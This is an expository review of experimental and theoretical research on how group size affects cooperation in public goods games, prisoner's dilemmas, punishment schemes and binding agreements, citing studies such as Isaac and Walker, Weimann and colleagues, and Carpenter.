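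Opportunists replace f with 4f(1 − f) in the rule for cooperating. This term reaches its maximum of 1 when half the group cooperates. The upper critical size is still 77, because f also has a maximum of 1. The lower critical size rises from 10 to 18, because the first few cooperators now count for about four times as much.

Opportunists never all cooperate for long. In a simulated group of 10 with a horizon of 10, about eight cooperated at a time. When members were identical, they took turns free-riding, but small differences between them were enough for the same people to free-ride throughout. With the horizon of 50 and no mistakes, the rule implies a cooperative state in which about 95% of members contribute in a group of 18, 74% in a group of 60 and 54% in a group of 77. Cooperation among opportunists therefore declines gradually as groups grow, before becoming impossible.

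Late information disrupts cooperation more among opportunists than among members with bandwagon expectations, for whom delay did not make either state unstable. Opportunists may all see an old, high level of cooperation and defect together, then see the resulting low level and return together. A simulated group of 10 swung back and forth in this way when its information was one time step old. With a shorter horizon and a delay of four steps, the group alternated between near-total defection and irregular swings. More noise or more diversity steadied the oscillations.

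### Does anyone believe in being imitated?

Huberman and Glance assume the belief in imitation rather than deriving it from what the members do. They admit that its mathematical form is "somewhat arbitrary", but argue that other forms would give similar dynamics if the expected influence rose with f/n.

A more serious problem is that the belief is usually false within the model. In the main example, members of a fully cooperating group of 20 that makes no mistakes keep contributing as long as more than 23% of the group does. If one defects, the other 19 see 95% cooperation and carry on, so the defector saves 0.875 per time step and loses nothing. Only in a group of exactly 77 would one defection make everyone else stop. Huberman and Glance call the model's resting states Nash equilibria, but most are not in the usual sense, since a member who understood the others' behaviour would defect.

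People may hold the belief anyway. Huberman and Glance cite voting experiments by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, in which many people treated their own choice as a sign of what others would choose, although it had no effect on the others' choices. These experiments make it more plausible that people hold the belief, but give no reason to think that it weakens in proportion to group size.

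Players can also have real influence over others in equilibrium. Ambrus and Pathak (2011), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, modelled groups that contain both selfish players and reciprocators. The selfish players contribute early because this induces the reciprocators to contribute later, and they lose that incentive as the last round approaches. They are right to believe that they influence others, but the model predicts that contributions decline steadily instead of collapsing suddenly after a long wait.

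Large groups may also fail to cooperate without any belief in imitation. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) consider players who do not know whether the others will follow a grim trigger or always defect. If each of the others is equally likely to do either, the chance that all of them will cooperate is one half with two players and 1 in 256 with nine. In one version of their game, cooperation can be an equilibrium at every group size once the discount factor reaches 0.5. But a player with these doubts does better by cooperating only if the discount factor is above 0.67 with two players, 0.89 with four and 0.996 with nine.

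In one experiment, groups of two, three, four, six and nine played for an average of 60 seconds, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Group size did not change what a player earned when everyone cooperated, when no one did, or when that player alone cooperated or defected. Players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs but only 13% of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation. Groups of four or more rarely did, and lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute.

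Their theory predicted the direction of this effect but not its strength. The discount factor in the experiment was about 0.998, high enough to make cooperating the better choice even in groups of nine. Still, doubt that the others would cooperate seems a more natural explanation than a belief in imitation, since these groups mostly failed to establish cooperation. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczon, Vespa and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of doubt in groups of two, four and ten, and found that it no longer predicted the outcome once players had an explicit way to coordinate.

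### Two lasting states in Honduran villages?

The Honduran experiments by Papamichalis and colleagues provide some evidence on whether real groups settle into two lasting states. Between June 2022 and June 2023, villagers played on tablets in fixed groups of five. The experimenters doubled the pot, so the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was 0.4. Players saw their group's result after each round and did not know how many rounds there would be.

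Average contributions fell from just over 7 of the 12 lempiras to about 6, while the differences between players' contributions grew. After the third round, the contributions formed two clusters. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigned each player to a hidden "low" or "high" state, with average contributions of about 4 and 9 lempiras. In this model, players had a 99% chance of staying in the low state from one round to the next and a 97% chance of staying in the high state. A player's choices in the first three rounds also predicted fairly well which state they would end up in.

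Players' raw choices look less settled than the statistical model's estimates, because the model treats many changes as noise. Players switched between giving above and below the first-round average in about 19% of the rounds where they could have. About 43% of players crossed a threshold of 6 lempiras at least twice. Of the 1,527 who began high, 472 ended low, and of the 1,064 who began low, 195 ended high.

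Papamichalis and colleagues also report a "tipping point" at about 5.75 lempiras, but it works in the opposite way from Huberman and Glance's threshold. In the model, groups near the threshold move away from it, up if they are just above it and down if they are just below. In the villages, players tended to move toward 5.75 lempiras, giving less in the next round if they had given more than that and more if they had given less. Some of this may be chance, since someone who gives an unusually large amount in one round will often give a more typical amount in the next.

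Another difference is that the high and low states belong to individuals, so one group of five can contain both. The 60% critical mass comes from comparing whole villages, each usually with three or four groups that could not see one another, so it does not show that a group tips when 60% of its own members cooperate. The model could produce a 60% threshold in these games (b = 2, c = 1, n = 5) if players reconsidered once per round and looked five rounds ahead. But nobody measured the players' horizons, and with a different horizon the model would fit a different threshold equally well.

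The experiments give more support to the idea that people imitate one another. If each of the four others fully matched the average of their own partners, one person's extra lempira would lead each of them to give a quarter of a lempira more in the next round, or one lempira in all. In a group of 50, the total response would still be one lempira, spread over 49 people. This is close to the influence that Huberman and Glance's members expect to have when everyone cooperates. However, the estimate of full matching is uncertain. Another of the paper's calculations put the response at about 0.75 rather than 1, and one that relied on the chance make-up of the groups gave a range from −0.14 to 0.90, which includes zero.

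Papamichalis and colleagues instead attribute the split to a dislike of giving exactly what the others gave. But they estimated this dislike to be close to zero for about 96% of players, so the explanation has little support. They also never varied group size, the multiplier or the horizon, which determine the critical size in Huberman and Glance's model. Ten rounds are too few to show whether a high-contributing group would eventually collapse.

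## What do experiments find when only the number of players changes?

The effect of adding players to a linear public goods game depends heavily on whether experimenters hold the marginal per capita return (MPCR) or the group multiplier constant. If the MPCR stays the same, larger groups usually contribute at least as much as smaller ones, although this can reverse when the MPCR is high and the same people play together repeatedly. If the multiplier stays the same, larger groups contribute less or about the same. In most of these experiments, the players are anonymous strangers who cannot punish or exclude anyone.

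### The same return for each contributor

In Isaac and Walker's 1988 experiment, groups of 4 and 10 played ten rounds with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.30 or 0.75. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in small groups*, calculated average contributions from the original data. With the lower MPCR, groups of 4 contributed 13% of their tokens and groups of 10 contributed 29%. With the higher MPCR, groups of 4 contributed 50% and groups of 10 contributed 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

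Some critics objected that ten people are still a small group. Isaac and colleagues therefore tried groups of 40 and 100, which were too large for their laboratories and too expensive to pay in cash. They used students from economics courses in Indiana and Arizona, who logged on to a computer network and made one decision every few days. Most earned up to three points on their final course grade instead of money. The 87 groups had 1,908 members in all, but only six of the groups had 100 members. Nosenzo and colleagues give these average contributions:

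| MPCR | 4 players | 10 players | 40 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

With a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than twice as much as groups of 4. With an MPCR of 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Raising the MPCR from 0.30 to 0.75 more than doubled contributions in groups of 4 but had no effect in groups of 40 or 100.

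The grading system may have encouraged contributions in large groups. Isaac and colleagues gave every student the same range of possible credit by basing it on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest amounts anyone could earn in that game. With a fixed MPCR, the highest possible earnings grow with group size, so each token was worth much less credit in a large group. By their formula, a student who contributed everything in every round at an MPCR of 0.30 gave up about 1.3 points of the course grade in a group of 4, 0.6 in a group of 10 and 0.07 in a group of 100.

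Absences also complicate the comparison, because the software recorded a student who missed a round as contributing nothing. In the later rounds, 35% to 45% of students in groups of 100 did not log on. In groups of 4 with the lower MPCR, absences reached about 60%. Some of the gap between 18% and 40% therefore comes from differences in attendance, although skipping a round may itself be a way of free-riding.

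Isaac and colleagues also had three groups of 40 play for cash in a single sitting by linking rooms in the two states. With an MPCR of 0.30, these groups contributed even more than the groups of 40 that played for credit. There were only three such groups, and the members of the third had already played in the first two. Still, the results make it unlikely that course credit or absences produced the whole effect, and Isaac and Walker's smaller cash experiment supports the same conclusion.

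An MPCR of 0.30 is high for a group of 100, since one token produces 30 tokens for the group. The public goods that worried Mancur Olson give each contributor almost nothing back. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested returns as low as 0.02. They connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play at once for cash. In each of ten rounds, each student had €1.20 to split between keeping and contributing. A silent video link let the students see that the other rooms were real. Altogether, 5,160 students took part, with eight groups for each combination of group size and return.

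| MPCR | 8 players | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | | | | | 11% | 13% |
| 0.04 | | | 10% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.06 | | 12% | 20% | 19% | 26% | |
| 0.12 | | | 26% | 31% | | |
| 0.25 | 27% | | | | | |

Weimann and colleagues found that contributions tended to rise with group size at every MPCR they tested in groups of different sizes. Raising the MPCR increased contributions more than enlarging the group did. In groups of 100, doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 increased contributions from 13% to 23%, even though it reduced the loss on each euro contributed only from 98 cents to 96.

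Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups with tiny individual returns, because groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of 8 with an MPCR of 0.25. That conclusion is too strong. By the tenth round, the groups of 100 were contributing 8% of their money with an MPCR of 0.04 and 4% with an MPCR of 0.02, while the groups of 8 were still contributing 13%. Large groups of strangers did contribute at first, which Olson's argument gives no reason to expect. But Olson was writing about organisations that have to collect dues year after year, and these groups had nearly stopped contributing within ten rounds.

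The positive effect of group size also appears outside student samples. In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) had 1,110 people from the general population play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Larger groups contributed more, although Weimann and colleagues describe the effect as weak.

### When larger groups fall apart faster

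Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that earlier experimenters had missed a negative effect of group size because they had rarely studied groups of fewer than four. They had 364 students in Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups. After each round, players saw what every other member had contributed.

With an MPCR of 0.30, larger groups contributed more, as usual. Groups of eight contributed 23% on average and groups of four contributed 11%. With an MPCR of 0.75, however, pairs contributed 72%, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. The difference between pairs and groups of eight is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between groups of four and eight is less certain, because there were only 10 to 20 groups of each size and the averages are noisy, as the dip at three shows.

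With the high MPCR, groups of every size began with contributions between 71% and 77%. Contributions in pairs then held fairly steady until the last round, while those in groups of eight fell throughout. With the low MPCR, the larger groups contributed more in the first round, 52% against 40%, and contributions then fell at about the same speed in both sizes. Group size therefore seems to affect both how much people give at the start and how long they keep it up, and the two effects can run in opposite directions. When contributions start above 70%, larger groups have little room to start higher, so their faster decline has the larger effect.

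One explanation for the faster decline is that a single free-rider can lead the rest of a group to contribute less. If one person in five free-rides whatever the others do, 64% of pairs contain no free-rider, compared with 17% of groups of eight. But a free-rider lowers the average much less in a group of eight than in a pair, so the explanation works best if conditional cooperators react to the lowest contribution they see rather than the average. Players in Nottingham could see every contribution, while those in the games with 40 or 100 players saw only a total or an average, which may be one reason free-riders did less damage in the larger games.

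Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, got nearly the opposite result for small groups with almost the same return. Each of their 66 students in Arizona played in groups of two, four and eight, with an endowment of 20 points and an MPCR of 0.7, and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. Contributions rose from 4.9 points in pairs to 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight.

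Li and Noussair's games were not repeated, so pairs had no chance to build trust and had only the disadvantage that a contribution helps one other person instead of seven. In Nottingham, each member of a pair could respond to the other's last contribution, and withholding a contribution punished only the person who deserved it. This suggests that pairs do well because their members can respond to each other, not because people feel more obliged to a single partner.

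Li and Noussair also had the students fill in the same kind of table as the Zurich students. The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed with group size, at 45% in pairs and 48% in the two larger groups. Two thirds of the students kept the same type at all three sizes. Among those who were conditional cooperators at every size, an extra point from the others raised their own contribution by 0.76 points in pairs and 0.80 in groups of eight.

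If people respond to others' contributions by the same rules in a larger group but contribute more, they probably expect others to contribute more too. Li and Noussair draw this conclusion, though they inferred participants' beliefs from contributions rather than asking about them. Their conclusion agrees with that of Gächter and Marino Fages. It is less clear why people would expect this. Perhaps they see that contributions do more good in a larger group and assume that others see it too.

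### The same total gain

Many of the same experiments also allow comparisons at a constant multiplier between a small group with a high MPCR and a larger group with a proportionately lower one. In the table below, the comparisons with multipliers of 3 and 30 come from Isaac and colleagues, and the rest come from Weimann and colleagues.

| Group multiplier | Smaller group | Its contributions | Larger group | Its contributions |
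|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 players | 12% | 60 players | 11% |
| 2 | 8 players | 27% | 100 players | 13% |
| 2.4 | 40 players | 19% | 60 players | 20% |
| 3 | 4 players | 43% | 10 players | 26% |
| 3.6 | 30 players | 26% | 60 players | 26% |
| 30 | 40 players | 39% | 100 players | 40% |

The larger group contributed clearly less only where the smaller one had fewer than ten members. Once both groups had 20 or more, contributions were almost identical. With a multiplier of 3, going from 4 to 10 players lowered the MPCR from 0.75 to 0.30 and cut contributions by two fifths. With a multiplier of 30, going from 40 to 100 players lowered the MPCR by the same amount but made no difference to contributions. The crowding that Isaac and Walker identified therefore mattered a great deal when a very small group became a small one, and little or not at all after that. These comparisons use averages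 from a handful of groups, but they come from two research teams with very different procedures.

The largest public goods experiment of this kind fits the pattern. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, recruited about 1,000 Spanish volunteers for one game and 100 for another. Players made one decision a day for 14 days. The MPCR was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one, so the multiplier was 10 in both. Contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. Across all the study's games, contributions started at about 47% of the endowment. In these two games, they rose slightly over the first three days, then fell more slowly than in a typical laboratory game.

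There was only one group of each size, so the experiment compares just two groups, despite its many players. The slow decline may also be partly due to the software, which usually repeated a player's last choice when they missed a day, whereas the software in the course-credit games entered a zero. Players could miss only two days before being removed, which limits the effect. The result also does not show that a group of 1,000 would match a group of 100 if the good were non-rival, because with the same MPCR the larger group would have had ten times as much to gain.

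Barcelo and Capraro tested both kinds of game on American workers from an online labour market, who each played once for a few cents. In the public goods game, the MPCR was 0.5 at both group sizes. Players contributed an average of 3.9 of their 10 cents in groups of 4 and 6.9 in groups of 40. The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%, and the share who gave everything rose from 31% to 61%. In the n-person prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator pays 10 cents and the others share 30, cooperation instead fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in groups of 11.

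They conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that size helps only when it raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers its cost. Isaac and Walker, who found no pure numbers effect, compared games with a fixed MPCR, so the two teams can agree on every observation and still disagree about the pure effect of size. The prisoner's dilemma has one advantage as a test, because adding players changes neither the cooperator's loss nor the total gain.

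Their comparison of 2 with 11 players cannot show whether cooperation falls gradually or drops once a pair gains a third member. They chose a pair because their theory predicted that cooperation might already be very low with three players. Barcelo and Capraro mention a repeated game with two to five players in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated at similar rates. Other prisoner's dilemmas, including Martínez-Martínez and Normann's continuous game, suggest that cooperation keeps falling beyond three players. Nosenzo and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1970s with groups of three, six and nine, in which larger groups cooperated less even though the loss to a cooperator and the gain to the group stayed the same.

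Experiments on price competition, where players act as firms and cooperate by colluding to keep prices high, give similar results. Nosenzo and colleagues review several experiments in which two firms often colluded and four or more rarely did. In some of these experiments, textbook theory predicted the same price regardless of the number of firms.

### When extra contributors add nothing

In both of Barcelo and Capraro's games, every extra cooperator adds as much as the last, but the benefit of many real goods has a limit. If the victims of an attack need 50 litres of blood, any more than that won't save anyone. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports a game with such a limit, played by 1,195 online workers. Each of the first ten cooperators gave up 10 cents and raised everyone's payoff by 5 cents. Any further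 cooperator paid 10 cents and added nothing.

About 100 people played at each of 12 group sizes from 3 to 100. The cooperation rate rose by almost two percentage points with each additional member until groups reached 15, then fell by about a fifth of a point with each further member. Capraro and Barcelo argue that this could explain why field studies often find that groups of intermediate size do best.

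The evidence for the peak is weaker than it looks. A standard test found no significant curve, so Capraro and Barcelo fitted one line to the sizes up to 15, chosen because cooperation was highest there, and another to the sizes above it. Splitting data at their highest point makes a rise and a fall more likely to appear even when the underlying trend is flat.

A lower rate of cooperation in the largest groups would not be a failure in this game either, because ten cooperators produce the whole benefit. A group of 100 does best if 90 of its members keep their money. Coordination is then part of the players' problem, since nobody knows which ten will cooperate.

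Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) tested the idea again in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* and did not find the peak. They had the same people play in groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5, in eight sessions two weeks apart. The benefit stopped growing after 10 cooperators for some players and after 20 for others. Cooperation rose with group size under both rules, with no detectable difference between them. About half the players defected every time, and slightly under a tenth always cooperated.

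In this experiment, every player faced the largest group first and the smallest last, so a decline in cooperation over the four months would look just like a positive effect of group size. The players learned nothing about the others' choices between sessions, which removes one common reason for a decline but not all of them. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 made all their decisions, and those who dropped out had cooperated about as often as those who stayed.

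### Which explanations fit?

Pure self-interest predicts zero contributions at every size, so it cannot explain any of these differences. The simplest alternative is that people cooperate more when the group has more to gain. Isaac and colleagues calculated how much each player would gain per round if everyone contributed everything instead of nothing. With an MPCR of 0.30, the gain was 10 cents in a group of 4, $1 in a group of 10 and $14.50 in a group of 100, before conversion into credit. This fits the rise in contributions at that MPCR. But with an MPCR of 0.75, the gain rose from $1 to $37 and contributions did not rise. If this gain affects cooperation, its effect must shrink as the gain grows.

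Isaac and colleagues also suggested that players contribute as a signal, in the hope that others will follow. A player who gives one token loses 1 − MPCR, and recovers the loss if the others respond with

(1 − MPCR)/MPCR

tokens between them. With an MPCR of 0.30 this is 2.3 tokens, or 0.78 from each of the others in a group of 4, 0.26 in a group of 10 and 0.02 in a group of 100. With an MPCR of 0.75 it is never more than 0.11 each. The largest differences in this number are between the small groups, which is where contributions differed most.

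To test the idea, Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03, where each of the others would have to respond with 0.83 tokens for a contributed token to break even. Contributions fell quickly, as the theory predicted. However, the multiplier was only 1.2, the same as for 4 players with an MPCR of 0.30, so the total gain could explain the result just as well.

Signalling cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody can respond to a signal sent in the last round, yet 15% to 20% of the players in groups of 100 still contributed everything then, while 35% to 40% contributed nothing. Barcelo and Capraro's players had only one round, and those in the larger public goods game still contributed far more than those in the smaller one.

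Weimann and colleagues propose that people cooperate more when the benefit of doing so is easier to see. They measure this by the distance between the actual MPCR and the lowest one at which contributing benefits the group:

d = MPCR − 1/n.

The value d is also the group's net gain from one token, divided by the number of members. Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 and groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 both have a d of 0.01, and they contributed 13% and 12%. Because d cannot exceed the MPCR, adding members to an already large group hardly raises d, which may be why the effect of size levels off.

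In 9 of the 12 statistical comparisons that Weimann and colleagues made, a curve based on d predicted contributions better than the alternatives, which included the total gain and the share of members who must contribute for contributors to break even. But d was no higher than 0.125 in any of their games, and the curve is not reliable beyond that range. In one main version, it peaks at a d of about 0.09 and falls to roughly zero at 0.2, the value for Isaac and colleagues' groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30, yet those groups contributed 26%. Weimann and colleagues also did not measure how clearly players saw the benefit, so d may equally reflect the size of the gain or its visibility.

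Neither a concern for the total gain nor a dislike of inequality can by itself explain both of Barcelo and Capraro's results. People who care about the total gain should give more in the larger public goods game, where each contribution does more good, but group size should not affect their choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

Inequality has the opposite effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who keeps their money while everyone else cooperates finishes with 40 cents. Their partner in a pair finishes with nothing, but the others in a group of 11 finish with 27 cents each, so the defector has less to feel guilty about in the larger group. In the public goods game, a lone free-rider finishes 10 cents ahead of the others at either size. A model that includes both motives gets the direction of both results right, but this is a weak test because the model has two adjustable parameters and only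 two results to explain. Barcelo and Capraro's preferred theory has no adjustable parameters and also gets both directions right, but it predicts no cooperation in groups of 11, where 26% cooperated.

The role of beliefs is better supported, because people's rules for responding to others changed so little with group size. Beliefs can also explain a fall in cooperation if players worry that someone will defect, as in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's theory. In a public goods game with a fixed MPCR, by contrast, a player can expect enough contributions from a large group even if some members give nothing. But the beliefs themselves need explaining, and in these experiments their most likely causes are the individual return and the total gain, which players can see, and what others did in earlier rounds.

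### What the meta-analyses can settle

Nosenzo and colleagues report that Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis, which combined the results of 27 linear public goods experiments, found that larger groups contributed more. The result was significant only at the 10% level, which means that data like these would turn up about one time in ten if size had no effect. Few experiments with groups of 40 or more had been run by then. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet later analyzed 2,340 studies and found inconsistent support for an effect of group size.

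This inconsistent support is to be expected, given the experiments above. An average over prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games mixes studies in which the total gain stays constant with studies in which it grows with the group. It also mixes single games, in which pairs have no special advantage, with repeated games, in which they do. Adding more such studies makes the average more precise but no more useful for predicting what would happen to a particular group if it doubled in size. Knowing how the return to each member would change would help more.

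### Ten rounds and several years

Even the best of these experiments provide little evidence about groups that last for years, partly because players adjust to the length of the game. Isaac and colleagues ran some groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30 for longer than usual. Average contributions fell from 58% to 7% over 40 rounds and, in a single group, from 51% to 19% over 60 rounds. Contributions fell more slowly when more rounds remained, so a low contribution in the tenth round is partly a response to the game being about to end.

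None of these experiments varied group size in games this long. Length could matter a great deal, because in Nottingham the disadvantage of larger groups did not show in the first round and grew with repetition.

Players in the large games also had better information than members of most large groups. After every round, the computer told them exactly how much the group had contributed, whereas people in a town or a trade union usually have to guess. When Pereda, Tamarit and their colleagues replaced the average with a list of how many players had given each amount, contributions in groups of 100 moved to the extremes, with many players giving everything and many nothing. The average contribution changed much less. How members learn what others gave can therefore affect contributions even when group size stays the same.

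Anonymity may be the most important limitation of these experiments. Most of them make members strangers at every group size, so that only the number of players and the payoffs can differ. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but it removes much of what may help small groups outside the laboratory. In a village of 50, unlike a city of 50,000, people know one another, hear about it when someone shirks, and have to face that person the next day.

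## Do punishment, communication and rule-making still work in larger groups?

In most of the experiments above, players could react to a free-rider only by contributing less themselves. People outside the laboratory can also watch one another, talk to a free-rider, impose a penalty or agree on rules, but all of this may get harder as the group grows. In a group of four, each member has three others to watch, and there are six pairs who might need to talk. In a group of 40, those numbers rise to 39 and 780. Carpenter's *Punishing free-riders* (2006) quotes David Hume, who argued that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails if he drops out. Hume thought a thousand people could not do it, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

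Punishment also creates a second dilemma. If a member pays to reduce a free-rider's earnings and the free-rider then starts to contribute, everyone benefits, but only the punisher has paid. Each member therefore does better if somebody else punishes. People punish anyway, and penalties raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange of 187 experimental results on rewards and penalties. But most such experiments use small groups, where few others could punish instead.

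### How many people does each member need to watch?

Carpenter ran a public goods game with 735 students in groups of 5 and 10, with an MPCR of 0.375 or 0.75. In each of ten rounds, players divided 20 experimental francs between themselves and the common pot. They could then assign penalty points to the members they monitored. Depending on the session, each player monitored all of the others, half of them, one or none. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 franc, but five cost 9 francs and ten cost 30. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so punishers were unlikely to benefit if a free-rider later contributed more.

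In Carpenter's experiment, groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of five under every monitoring rule. When players could punish all or half of the others, contributions held roughly steady in groups of five and rose to nearly 100% in groups of ten. When each player could punish only one other member, contributions were no higher than without punishment. Carpenter estimates that each penalty point raised a free-rider's next contribution by about 0.3 francs when everyone could punish, 0.6 when half could, and 0.1 when only one player could.

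These results don't show whether punishment needs a certain share of the group to be watching or a certain number of people. Half of the others means two people in a group of five and four or five in a group of ten. With the lower MPCR, two watchers made no clear difference in groups of five, while four or five made a large difference in groups of ten. Punishment could work in a town of 10,000 if a handful of watchers is enough, but not if it takes half the population.

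Individual players punished less in the larger groups. After controlling for the amount of free-riding, members of groups of ten spent about 2.5 francs less per round than members of groups of five, a large difference given the average of 2.8. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, since people are less likely to step in when others could. *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement* (Kamei, 2018) found a much smaller drop when outsiders paid to punish players in a prisoner's dilemma, so total punishment still rose with the number of punishers.

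Carpenter argues that the larger number of punishers made up for the lower spending of each. But the same regressions imply that a free-rider in a group of ten received about one point fewer per round than an equally uncooperative player in a group of five. Another explanation, which the economist Marco Casari pointed out, is that each franc spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings more in the larger groups. With an MPCR of 0.375, a lone free-rider among full contributors earned 50 francs in a group of five and 87.5 in a group of ten. One point took away a tenth of those earnings, which was 5 francs in the small group and 8.75 in the large one, for the same price.

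This cannot be the whole explanation. Groups of ten with an MPCR of 0.375 did no worse than groups of five with an MPCR of 0.75, even though both had a group multiplier of 3.75 and a punishment point took about the same amount from a lone free-rider (8.75 francs in the groups of ten and 8 in the groups of five).

### Forty people with the same fines

Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011), in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, removed this complication by ensuring that every token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target at any group size. They had 560 students in Hangzhou play in fixed groups of 4 or 40, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Half of the sessions began with punishment. Players saw each other player's contribution, but the computer scrambled the labels after every round so that nobody acquired a reputation. The table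 averages the two orders.

| | 4 players, MPCR 0.4 | 40 players, MPCR 0.4 | 40 players, MPCR 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group multiplier | 1.6 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Contributions without punishment | 35% | 48% | 12% |
| Contributions with punishment | 62% | 76% | 29% |
| Tokens each player spent on punishment in ten rounds | 8 | 30 | 9 |
| Share of low contributors who received a penalty | 64% | 73% | 41% |

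When the marginal per capita return (MPCR) stayed the same, punishment raised contributions by about as much in groups of 40 as in groups of four, but players in the larger groups spent more than three times as much on it. When the multiplier stayed the same, they spent about as much as players in groups of four, but punishment raised contributions less. By the last round, it added only about 3 tokens out of 20 to each player's contribution, compared with nearly 11 in the groups of four.

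Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to poor coordination among punishers. If a quarter of the members contribute little and each of the others buys one penalty point, the only low contributor in a group of four gets three points. In a group of 40, the 30 punishers have to choose among ten low contributors without knowing whom the others will punish. The average is still three points each, but if the punishers choose at random, about 41% of the low contributors get fewer than three and 35% get more. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of Punishment* (2013), the published version of the study, compares this to a shared office where some people never clean the microwave. Three colleagues can easily let one culprit know they are annoyed, but 30 colleagues may not bother to confront all ten.

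A lower MPCR also makes free-riding harder to deter. When the MPCR is 0.4, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by not contributing, and four penalty points cancel that gain. When the MPCR is 0.04, the player gains 19.2, and cancelling the gain takes seven points.

Higher contributions did not always leave people better off, because fines and fees destroy money. In the groups of four, the extra contributions earned each player about 32 tokens over ten rounds, while punishment cost each player up to 33. In the groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.4, the extra contributions earned each player about 800 tokens, and punishment cost at most 120. Punishment was therefore most worthwhile in a large group sharing a non-rival good. However, there were only six groups of 40 at each MPCR, and everyone could see every contribution, which is rarely possible in groups of 40 outside a laboratory.

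### Withholding help from one person

People can also respond to a free-rider without fines, by refusing to help that person while still helping everyone else. In *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (2023), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025) under another title, Jia, Romić and colleagues tested how much this freedom matters. They placed 735 Chinese students on grids of 49 positions, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 50 rounds. Cooperating with a neighbour cost 2 tokens and gave that neighbour 6. In some sessions, players had to treat all four neighbours the same way. In others, some or all players could choose separately for each neighbour.

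When everyone had to treat all neighbours alike, players cooperated 14% of the time, according to Kobe University, one of the institutions involved. When everyone could choose separately for each neighbour, they cooperated about 81% of the time. Rates fell in between in sessions that mixed the two kinds of player. Choosing separately let a player with three cooperative neighbours and one defector stop helping the defector without hurting the others. Most players did this, cooperating with neighbours who had cooperated and defecting against those who had not.

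Retaliation is only part of the explanation, because cooperation was already at 73% in the first round, before anyone had anything to retaliate against. In experiments with the usual restriction, it starts at about 40%. Players may have expected their neighbours to behave better when they could respond to each one individually, or they may have been more willing to risk 2 tokens on one person than 8 on four people at once.

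Jia and colleagues did not vary group size, and nobody in their game produced a good for the whole group. Once players could choose separately for each neighbour, they were in effect playing four two-person games at once. The experiment therefore supports the idea that reciprocity works when people can direct it at individuals, but it does not show how they could do so with a good such as clean air or a sea wall, which nobody can withhold from one neighbour. Members would then need something else to withhold, such as help with a private job.

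### Agreeing to be bound

Groups can avoid the cost of repeated punishment if members agree in advance to a rule that forces them to contribute. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) studied whether larger groups can reach such an agreement. In the experiment, 308 students in Frankfurt played online for 20 rounds in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each player received 10 points per round, and the multiplier was 2.4 at every group size, so the MPCR fell from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.2.

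Each round had three stages:

1. Players said, without consulting one another, whether they were willing to commit all 10 points.
2. The volunteers learned how many they were and voted on whether to make the commitment binding. A single vote against was enough to block it.
3. If the vote passed, the computer contributed the volunteers' points and charged each of them 1 point for the arrangement. Everyone else could contribute whatever they liked. If the vote failed, all players chose freely.

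A volunteer's potential gain depended on the share of the group bound by the agreement, not on the group's size. If nobody contributed, everyone earned 10 points. If half the group was bound and the others contributed nothing, each bound member earned 11 and each outsider 22. If three quarters were bound, members earned 17 and outsiders 28. If everyone was bound, everyone earned 23. Players who cared only about money would therefore accept any agreement that covered at least half the group, at any of the three sizes.

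| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a binding agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Proposals with everyone on board, as a share of all proposals | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Of these, share that passed | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Proposals with at least three quarters but not everyone on board, as a share of all proposals | 27% | 32% | 43% |
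| Of these, share that passed | 44% | 11% | 13% |
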